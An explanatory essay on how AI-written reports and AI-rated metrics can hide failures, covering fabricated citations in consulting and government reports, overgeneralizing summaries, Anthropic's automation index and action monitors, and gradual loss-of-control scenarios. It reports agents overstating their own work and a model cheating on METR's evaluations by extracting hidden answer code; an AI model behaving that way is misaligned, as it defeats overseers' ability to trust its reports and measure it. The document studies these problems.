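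Some apparent evidence against this argument may be part of the problem it describes. Clarke expects reported feelings of security, healthcare statistics, life satisfaction and GDP all to look excellent in Christiano's scenario, because AI systems would be optimizing those figures. Christiano adds that people really would be getting richer for a while, so educated observers could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

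The speed of a failure also matters. Clarke notes that fast-moving harm is more likely to get people to act together but leaves them less time to do so. Slow harm may produce no clear warning, or only warnings people ignore. He is very uncertain how this will balance out for AI. In the calculation at the start of this section, pushback limits *T* for the faults it exposes. Whether that limit is twenty months or ten years matters greatly to claimants.

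### What each conclusion needs

The weak conclusion needs only modest versions of the premises. AI-written reports must influence some decisions and miss some kinds of failure more than others. Shared errors are enough to cause this unevenness, even if nobody optimizes reports to please their readers. The conclusion also holds if tribunals, newspapers and elections all keep working, provided they are slower than a good report would have been.

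But "slower" is relative to what the institution had before. An AI-written report that exposed half of all faults could speed up correction if the agency had relied on a few caseworkers who never looked at irregular pay. The same report could slow correction badly if the agency had given up a good sample of redone claims to save money. The five premises don't establish which case is more common, so the weak conclusion is plausible for many institutions but not true of all.

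The strong conclusion needs much more. AI systems would have to write almost all the evidence, including the evidence people use to check other evidence. Concealment would have to keep up with every attempt at repair, and outside signals would have to fail or come too late. People who discovered the failure would also have to be unable to do anything about it.

Clarke suggests five reasons why that might happen: competition that disadvantages anyone who gives up AI, lobbying by those who profit, honest disagreement about whether things are going badly, dependence on AI combined with the loss of human skills, and resistance from the AI systems themselves. Shah puts most weight on dependence and resistance. Dependence would be particularly damaging at the benefits agency. If it dismissed its caseworkers and nobody trained new ones, after some years no one could establish ground truth for a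 claim. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compares advanced AI to 100 billion employees who do most of the world's work. People would have no alternative to them, and the employees could stop anyone from reversing the arrangement.

Clarke's historical parallel is New Zealand, where Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe gained by trading, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, but together the tribes lost much of their control over the country. This supports the idea that individually sensible steps can lead a society to something it can't undo. It is weaker support for an argument about evidence, because the trade did make the Māori better off at first and no false statistics were needed. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive.

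Davidson sees a further problem for the strong conclusion. It requires AI systems to remain somewhat unreliable for years without becoming deliberately hostile, even though developers would have millions of highly capable AI systems working to fix this. He suspects that the systems would instead either improve or become a more familiar kind of threat, though he allows that the middle state might last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, also assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption.

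A single working correction channel can refute the strong conclusion for the failures it covers. At the agency, a dozen caseworkers who redid randomly chosen claims every month might be enough, as long as they worked from the original payslips and someone acted on what they found.

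## Invented, omitted and overstated findings in AI-written reports

A misleading report can invent, overstate or omit a finding, and some of these errors take far more work to catch than others. Suppose the benefits agency's monthly report cites a July audit that never took place. A manager who asks for a copy will find this out within minutes. Now suppose the audit did take place and found that a software update had cut payslip errors from 40 to 25 in a sample of 500 claims, but the reporting system writes that the update "fixed" payslip errors. To catch this, the manager has to read the audit and compare it with the report. An omission is even harder to catch. If the report leaves out four-weekly pay, a manager reading it has no cue to ask about it, and the evidence is scattered through 100,000 files.

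In most published reports, inventions are the easiest errors to catch and omissions the hardest, and this also affects which errors become public. But nobody outside the agency can look up an invented figure about its internal files, and a manager may well notice that a familiar table has disappeared.

### KPMG's report on agentic AI

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems, or AI agents, plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The report summarized KPMG's annual study of customer experience. One section described companies that were using AI, arranged by country and region, with 45 footnotes as evidence. An executive could have used it to judge how far competitors had got with AI.

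GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, examined those 45 citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations* (June 2026). It found that only five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had altered details, usually a paraphrased title and often a wrong author or date. The other twelve were too vague for GPTZero to tell what they referred to.

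GPTZero then judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported what KPMG had written. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Altered | 11 | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Untraceable | | | | 12 |

Five accurate citations are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no sign here that accurately cited claims were better supported. If KPMG had corrected every title, author and date, readers could have found all 33 sources, but 14 still would not have supported the text. Some of GPTZero's verdicts are harsh. It counted one source as not supporting its claim because the footnote seemed to be placed two paragraphs too late, and marked another down partly for being a poor source.

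Nearly all the unsupported claims made agentic AI look more common than the sources showed. In 11 of the 14 cases, GPTZero objected that the source didn't describe agentic AI. The "agents" in a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were people. A case study about AI agents at the East Japan Railway Company cited a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI and appeared years before anyone sold such agents. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out across many case studies, but these would still have misled an executive who averaged over them. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an LLM research tool for examples of agentic AI, and that the tool supplied them whether or not the sources contained any.

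Many false findings in AI-written reports are overstatements rather than pure inventions. KPMG described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents for real-time analytics. The closest source GPTZero could find was a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit investing in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up developing an AI platform to manage energy use. A reader who checked only that the source existed would have found nothing wrong.

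GPTZero gains from finding such errors, and it concedes that its citation checker raises some false alarms because it flags any citation it cannot verify online. The Financial Times provided separate evidence by checking with organisations named in the report. Its article, republished as Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, quotes the bank UBS as calling KPMG's description of its AI agents "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways confirmed that a claim about its agents was "not accurate", and Transport for London called another "misleading". KPMG had also written that the health service in Greater Manchester used AI agents to predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. The footnote led to an announcement about a lung cancer tool, and a spokesperson said that the claim "doesn't really align" with it.

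KPMG removed the report from its websites and began an investigation. It said it expected staff to check AI output and verify sources, but according to People Matters' *KPMG withdraws AI report after UBS, NHS and Swiss Railways dispute claims*, it did not explain how the errors got in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG's authors used, or how much of the work it did. GPTZero offers indirect evidence of AI's role, arguing that people make spelling mistakes and leave things out, but don't consistently paraphrase titles or mistake a source's topic for its author.

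The report had been public for more than seven months before its withdrawal. Three trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it in their answers. KPMG could take down its own copies but had no control over the articles or chatbot answers. One figure that spread was that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, which KPMG attributed to "KPMG research". Another KPMG report from the same month gave the share as 71%, and the figure for the year before was 64%. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a different survey. But someone who read the 55% figure in a trade magazine and then got it from a chatbot might take the chatbot's answer as confirmation, a mistake known as circular reporting.

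The affair also led to a small overstatement elsewhere. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the case, *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), includes a summary marked as AI-generated. The summary states as fact that AI generated the false citations and case studies, whereas GPTZero had called this likely. The claim may well be true, but a reader would have to check GPTZero's article to learn that it was uncertain.

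### False references in government reports

A case in Australia is closer to that of the benefits agency. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) uses an IT system to automate penalties for people on income support, under rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework. In December 2024 it hired Deloitte, another of the big four, to check whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist, acting on a tip from a welfare academic, asked the department about the report's references. Correspondence that DEWR later released shows that the report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had never written, one of them on five different pages, and a law journal article that did not seem to exist.

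Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance has published. Deloitte's staff had used an LLM to help analyse the system's code, with DEWR's permission. Shortly before delivering the report, they also gave AI tools the full source list and the draft citations, and asked for the citations to match a style guide. So nobody had asked the tools to find new sources. The staff had also used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case, which Deloitte later had to correct too. According to the letter, people reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

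In a letter of 8 September, DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the contract's original value of about A$440,000.

Deloitte insisted that the corrections did not affect its findings, and the department agreed. They may be right, since a report with invented footnotes can still reach correct conclusions. Deloitte's main finding was that it could not assure the government that the penalty system complied with the law. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from an opposition party, cites a separate inquiry by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who found that the automated system had unlawfully cancelled payments to more than 1,000 people over two years.

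Deloitte had also cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under a wrong title, in support of its proposals for the system's design. The journalist pointed out in the enquiry that the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title would help readers find the article, but the article still wouldn't support Deloitte's proposals. Deloitte supplied a corrected version of the report in September 2025, and according to the page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another version replaced it in February 2026 to make further corrections.

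Deloitte also had to reissue a 526-page healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador because of fake citations. iAfrica reports that officials there have since required bidders to disclose every intended use of AI.

South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI on 10 April 2026. ITWeb reports that the news outlet News24 then found that some of the academic journals it cited were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the policy's withdrawal the same month. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, he calls unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation".

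Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found faulty references in two 2025 reports on cybersecurity threats by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025). One link to a Microsoft page contained the name APT29, a common label for a Russian hacking group, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The link looked right to anyone who knew the subject, but it didn't work. "All it would have taken was one click," one of the researchers, Christian Dietrich, says in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. ENISA admitted the errors, blamed human error, and said it had used AI only for "minor editorial revisions".

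How quickly a reader would catch such errors depends on how common they are. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, reports 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one ENISA report and at least six false citations out of 67 in the South African draft. Checking ten random references would have given a reader about a 42% chance of finding a bad one in the ENISA report and about a 64% chance in the South African draft. In KPMG's report, checking two would have given a 99% chance. These figures are only roughly comparable, because GPTZero counted a paraphrased title as an error and the South African count covers sources that don't exist.

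People outside the institutions exposed all four cases. An academic and a journalist caught Deloitte's errors about seven weeks after the report's date, and News24 caught South Africa's within weeks. This is some evidence against the pessimists' fifth premise, that no other channel reveals failures in time. But these documents were public and had references that anyone could look up, neither of which is usually true of a benefits agency's monthly report.

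### What summaries lose

Invented findings have caused most of the scandals, but overstated and omitted findings probably matter more for a manager who reads summaries. To find them, someone has to compare an AI system's text with its sources, or with what an informed person would have included.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They judged whether each of about 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, was accurate, had sources that supported it, separated fact from opinion and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%), and some answers had more than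 one problem. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

Missing context is a form of omission, and the journalists could detect it because they already knew the stories. Ordinary users ask because they don't know the story, so they are less likely to notice what was left out, whereas they can discover bad sourcing by following a link. Missing context therefore isn't necessarily a smaller danger than bad sourcing, even though its figure was lower. The test is limited as evidence about management reports because it covered consumer chatbots answering questions about the news, and the judges worked for organisations that compete with those chatbots for an audience.

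*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured overstatement more directly, by comparing 4,900 summaries written by ten LLMs with the original scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether each summary made a broader claim than the text did, for example by turning "the treatment was effective in these patients" into "the treatment is effective", or by turning a result into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies tended to make the problem worse.

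They also compared LLM summaries with summaries by human experts, and found that the LLM summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which exaggerates the difference if it is read as a ratio of percentages. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the LLM summaries did, which is still a big difference but less than three times as many. A broader claim can be true, since a treatment may well work in other patients, but the reader can no longer tell that it hasn't been tested on them.

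At the benefits agency, a caseworker might write that "the update reduced errors among the 500 claims we checked in March." The summary for the head of the agency might shorten this to "the update reduces errors." The summary invents nothing, but it could lead her to extend the system to housing claims, which nobody has checked.

AI answers about official statistics are easier to test because they can be compared with published figures. StatGPT, a tool associated with the International Monetary Fund, has an LLM translate a question into a database query, so that the number comes from the official data and not from the model's memory. That should prevent most invented figures, but the LLM can still retrieve the wrong series. For example, someone who asks how fast an economy grew might get an official figure that includes inflation when they needed one that excludes it.

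### Agents that report on their own work

The summaries in these tests described other people's work, but an AI agent that carries out a long task usually also writes the report on it. The person who assigned the task may read little else. In April 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, described how AI agents overstate their own work on tasks that are hard to check.

Suppose the agency asks an agent to review 500 refused claims and explain any pattern in the errors. A manager could check a program by running a fixed set of tests, but the review is a few pages of plausible text. Those pages could look much the same whether the agent read all 500 files closely or read 60 and skimmed the rest. This difficulty can also affect training. If developers trained the agent with ratings of its finished reports, it could learn to write "I reviewed all 500 claims" either way, because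 raters would prefer that sentence and could seldom tell whether it was true. This is an example of the pessimists' third premise, and it doesn't require the agent to have any wish to deceive.

When a task is hard to check, researchers have to redo much of the work themselves to measure how often an agent claims too much. Their estimates are therefore least reliable for the tasks where overstatement is most likely to go unnoticed.

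### Whether matters are improving

More cases have come to light in the past two years, but this is a poor guide to how common they are, because more searching is likely to find more false citations. GPTZero found KPMG's errors with an automated search for false citations in publications, and it has also used its software on reports from Deloitte and EY and on papers for scientific conferences.

Repeated tests are better evidence, but their results conflict. Journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in an earlier test by the BBC alone, and in 37% in the BBC's part of the later international test. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. Developers may have worked harder on the errors users complain about, which would fit both results, though neither test was designed to show this. Both used models that developers have since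 replaced, so their percentages don't describe the systems of late 2026.

False references should become rarer, because publishers can use software to check that sources exist before publication. It is less clear that the reports would then be more accurate. The KPMG figures suggest that correcting the references could leave many unsupported claims in place, and readers would lose a clue that a report needs closer checking. The nonexistent books cited in Deloitte's report, for example, gave critics a reason to doubt the rest of it.

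The known cases are a biased sample because all four came to light when somebody tried to follow a reference. When an AI system leaves a failure out of a report, there is no reference to follow, so omissions could be either rare or widespread even though none are well known.

To find out what kinds of failure its reports miss, an institution has to start from known failures, not from the reports' text. The benefits agency could plant 50 claims with known faults among a month's files, including ten with simple arithmetic errors and ten with double payslips, and see which ones the reporting system picks up. If it reported nine of the arithmetic errors but only one of the double payslips, the managers would know that their report was missing most double payslips, which they could not have learned by checking its footnotes.

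## AI companies and their customers measuring AI with AI

Some AI developers already use their own models to measure what those models do. Claude, Anthropic's family of LLMs, does much of the research and engineering for new versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

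### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic calls the measure its R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. At the lowest level, AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL5 is full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution with no human involvement.

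Anthropic rated none of the work it measured at AL5, 26% at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, which leaves more than 64% at AL3 alone. The ratings come from internal work records, including Slack messages, and a rater must use them to decide whether a person directed Claude closely (AL3) or only supervised it (AL4). If a researcher asks Claude why a training run has slowed down and sends nine more messages before Claude finds the cause, one rater might call that direction and another supervision. If the raters moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4, the share that Claude leads would rise from 26% to more than 32%.

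The result also depends on what counts as a task. In a hypothetical laboratory, people lead 99 of 100 tasks in February and Claude leads one. By August, people still lead the same 99, but Claude also leads 34 new small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, such as rerunning old experiments with new settings. Claude now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, though it has taken over nothing that people led in February. If each of Claude's tasks would take a person one hour and each of the others ten, Claude leads about 3% of the work by hours. Anthropic's index may not have this problem, but readers would need the list of tasks and their weights to rule it out.

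LLM judges sometimes favour the answers of related models, so Claude models may not rate Claude's work fairly. For the trend, the main concern is whether the ratings' errors changed between February and August. In February, the raters placed less than 1% of all work at AL4. If people really did lead most of the work then, the raters can't have wrongly placed much more than 1% of the work from other levels at AL4. If that error rate was the same in August, false ratings explain only about one of the 26 points, and nearly all of the rise is real.

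The rise would be misleading if *f* had grown, which could happen if the records changed. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. If agents now write more of the records, they may overstate their own contribution, as agents sometimes do when reporting on long tasks. Anthropic could test for this by having researchers rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing Claude's ratings.

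According to the same post, Anthropic uses an automated monitor to screen every action before these agents carry it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Like the benefits agency's 1% error rate, this could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. A second system checks transcripts afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, according to Mint, and passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two per thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one or two million. Because software chooses which ones they see, the reviewers are unlikely to find kinds of misbehaviour that it doesn't recognize.

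### From a share of the work to a speed

When AI does a larger share of the work, progress does not speed up in direct proportion. Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a later estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Over roughly the same months, the share of work that Claude leads had grown more than 26-fold.

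Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how both can be true. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. If half of the work goes ten times as fast, the total gain is only about 1.8 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has met this limit itself, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude now writes it.

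An outside estimate in November put the pace higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

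This is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in August, because METR compared the present pace with the past, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be today without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, then AI contributes 0.8, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Anthropic would then be moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, which is less than double.

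The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. The system card for Haiku 5.5, another Claude model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, so an outsider who tested only released models could not have reproduced it.

Earlier in the year, Marcus argued in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control. METR's evidence goes further because it measures improvement in benchmark scores, which is a result of the research, rather than the amount of code. But METR warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could also underestimate future improvement if automating more research tasks speeds it up further.

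### Three scores for one model

In June, METR (2026) showed how much a scoring rule can matter. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

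| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | |

The results differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. Without the four cheating attempts, it succeeds in three out of six and its horizon is exactly 20 hours.

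How Sol compares with its rivals also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's figure for Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours.

There is a reasonable objection to each rule. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success rewards skill at finding leaks. Leaving it out removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a capable model, and this is why the middle interval is so wide. All three results also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because any cheating it misses counts as an ordinary success. METR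 considers none of the figures robust. By publishing all three instead of only the 11.3-hour figure, it at least let readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

### What customers can count

Customers who want to know whether an AI tool helps them can easily count activity, because software records it automatically. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to a program) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, or 2.6 million commits a week. A commit counts the same whether it fixes a fault or is later undone.

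Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers had become. He notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. One reader's comment points out a limit in the argument. If half of the work before AI was not coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then code output can at most double, however fast coding gets. A company whose code output has more than doubled must be using code differently, perhaps by writing more for each project or discarding more. Another comment describes people who test more product ideas because code now takes less effort to write, but find good ones about as often as before.

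The benefits agency could make a similar mistake with its own programmers. If an AI tool let them make forty changes a month instead of ten to the system that decides claims, they would be doing more, but the agency would still have to redo some claims to find out whether the system was refusing fewer people like the cleaner.

Outcomes are harder to count, and an AI company may use its own model for that too. For its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to assess anonymized transcripts of people using Claude in November 2025, including how complex the tasks were, how much autonomy Claude had and how successful it was. Researchers can study far more conversations this way than people could read. But a transcript usually ends before anyone knows the outcome. If Claude gives a customer a spreadsheet formula that looks right but gives a wrong result at the end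 of the quarter, the transcript contains the formula and the customer's thanks but not the later error. A Claude model that would have written the same formula is unlikely to mark it as a failure.

Customers can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial of AI programming tools, developers thought the tools had made them faster, but they had been slower. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan takes the trial to mean that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps with their own work, and uses it to question the gains that Anthropic's staff had reported. The slowdown is probably out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to new data on how AI "accelerates" software developers, and by November METR thought that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Even if AI now makes developers faster, they can just as easily misjudge by how much,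 so the trial is still a reason to doubt self-reports.

At least one safety decision has relied heavily on self-reports. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of its models automating R&D was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had come close to the maximum score on most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

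By October the self-reported gains were much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. The employees' estimates could still be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company's work overall would go about twice as fast, which is METR's estimate.

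### The case for publishing, and what an outsider would need

Anthropic argues that it should publish such figures because nobody else can. Public benchmarks show what a model can do, but *When AI builds itself* points out that they can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in its index, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other laboratories could produce the same index from their own data, with third parties validating it.

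This is a good argument for publishing the index. Without it, outsiders would have had no figure to question, and a company that only wanted to impress customers probably wouldn't have disclosed that AI had judged AI. But disclosing limits helps only the people who hear about them. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported the 26% without mentioning that Anthropic's own models had made the ratings. Others have already built on the figure. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

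An outsider who wanted to repeat the figures would need different things for each:

| Figure | What an outsider would need to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI R&D | The list of tasks and their weights, the work records, the rating model and its instructions, and people's ratings of a random sample |
| The monitor blocks one in 47,000 decisions | The decision logs and the monitor; to learn what it misses, also a set of actions known to be harmful |
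| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast | Scores and dates for every model, including unreleased ones, and the formula that combines the scores |
| GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours | Access to the model, METR's tasks, a transcript of every attempt, and METR's decisions on which ones were cheating |
| Staff are 12 times as productive | The wording of the polls and all the answers; to test the claim, also timed work on similar tasks with and without AI |
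| Claude's success in customers' conversations | The transcripts and Claude's instructions; to test its ratings, also a way to ask customers later how things turned out |

Most of this is confidential, and publishing some of it would expose customers' private conversations. Even METR could not publish much of what it saw, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", and that this would increase the risks that worry METR.

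That may justify withholding the causes of the speed-up, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the instructions Claude followed when it rated tasks, or how often people agreed with its ratings. Neither would help a competitor much in training a better model. For sensitive data, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies could share some metrics only with selected parties, such as governments and third-party auditors. It also recommends tracking several metrics together, because none measures the extent of automation perfectly and each can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. This works best when the metrics come from different sources. Claude's ratings of work records and a count of the code Claude writes could both rise because Claude had become more active, but a timed comparison of people working with and without Claude would not.

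## Correlated errors when many institutions use the same few models

An agency that doubts its reporting system could buy a second one to check the same files. The benefit depends on whether the two systems miss the same errors. Suppose the system that decides cases makes 1,000 wrong decisions in a month, and each reporting system misses 10% of them. If they miss errors independently, the second catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, and 10 (1%) get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 60 (6%) get past both. Testing each reporting system separately won't reveal the difference, because each misses 10% in both cases.

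Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* checkers are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation *ρ*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*)

independent checkers. The formula comes from averaging. If each checker's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* independent checkers has variance *σ*²/*n*. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*, so the average is only as precise as one from a smaller independent group. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Buying more of them hardly helps, since at that correlation even a thousand models are worth less than 1.7. The same arithmetic applies to several reports that all come from one human source.

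*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes nine LLM judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, a judge wrongly chose the label "contradiction". An agency also needs to know which errors all the judges make, because the effective number of judges only describes how precise their average is.

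### Twenty agencies with one reporting system

Algorithmic monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same model or on a few similar ones. Suppose twenty benefits agencies each use a reporting system that has a 30% chance of being unable to detect double payslips. If the systems are unrelated, about six agencies will miss the fault, but almost certainly some of the others will find it and can warn them. If all twenty use the same system, the expected number is still six, but there is a 30% chance that all of them miss it, and then nobody would see a discrepancy between their reports to ask about. An advantage of a shared system is that a single repair fixes it everywhere.

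Critics often compare institutions' reliance on the same few models with farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, because a tool that is more accurate for each user can leave all of its users worse off.

In their example, two firms want to hire one employee each. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a somewhat more accurate ranking tool available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. In one illustration, a firm that uses its own ranking hires candidate B while the other uses the tool and hires A. If both use the tool, one hires A and the other hires C, the tool's second choice. If B was better than C, neither firm corrects the tool's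 mistake.

One can work out a case in a ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose three candidates are worth 300, 100 and 0 to either firm. Staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the tool does so 60% of the time. The average value of each firm's new employee is then:

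| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both rely on staff | 168.4 | 168.4 |
| Firm 1 uses the tool, Firm 2 relies on staff | 173.7 | 166.2 |
| Both use the tool | 167.3 | 167.3 |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 167.3 instead of 168.4. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

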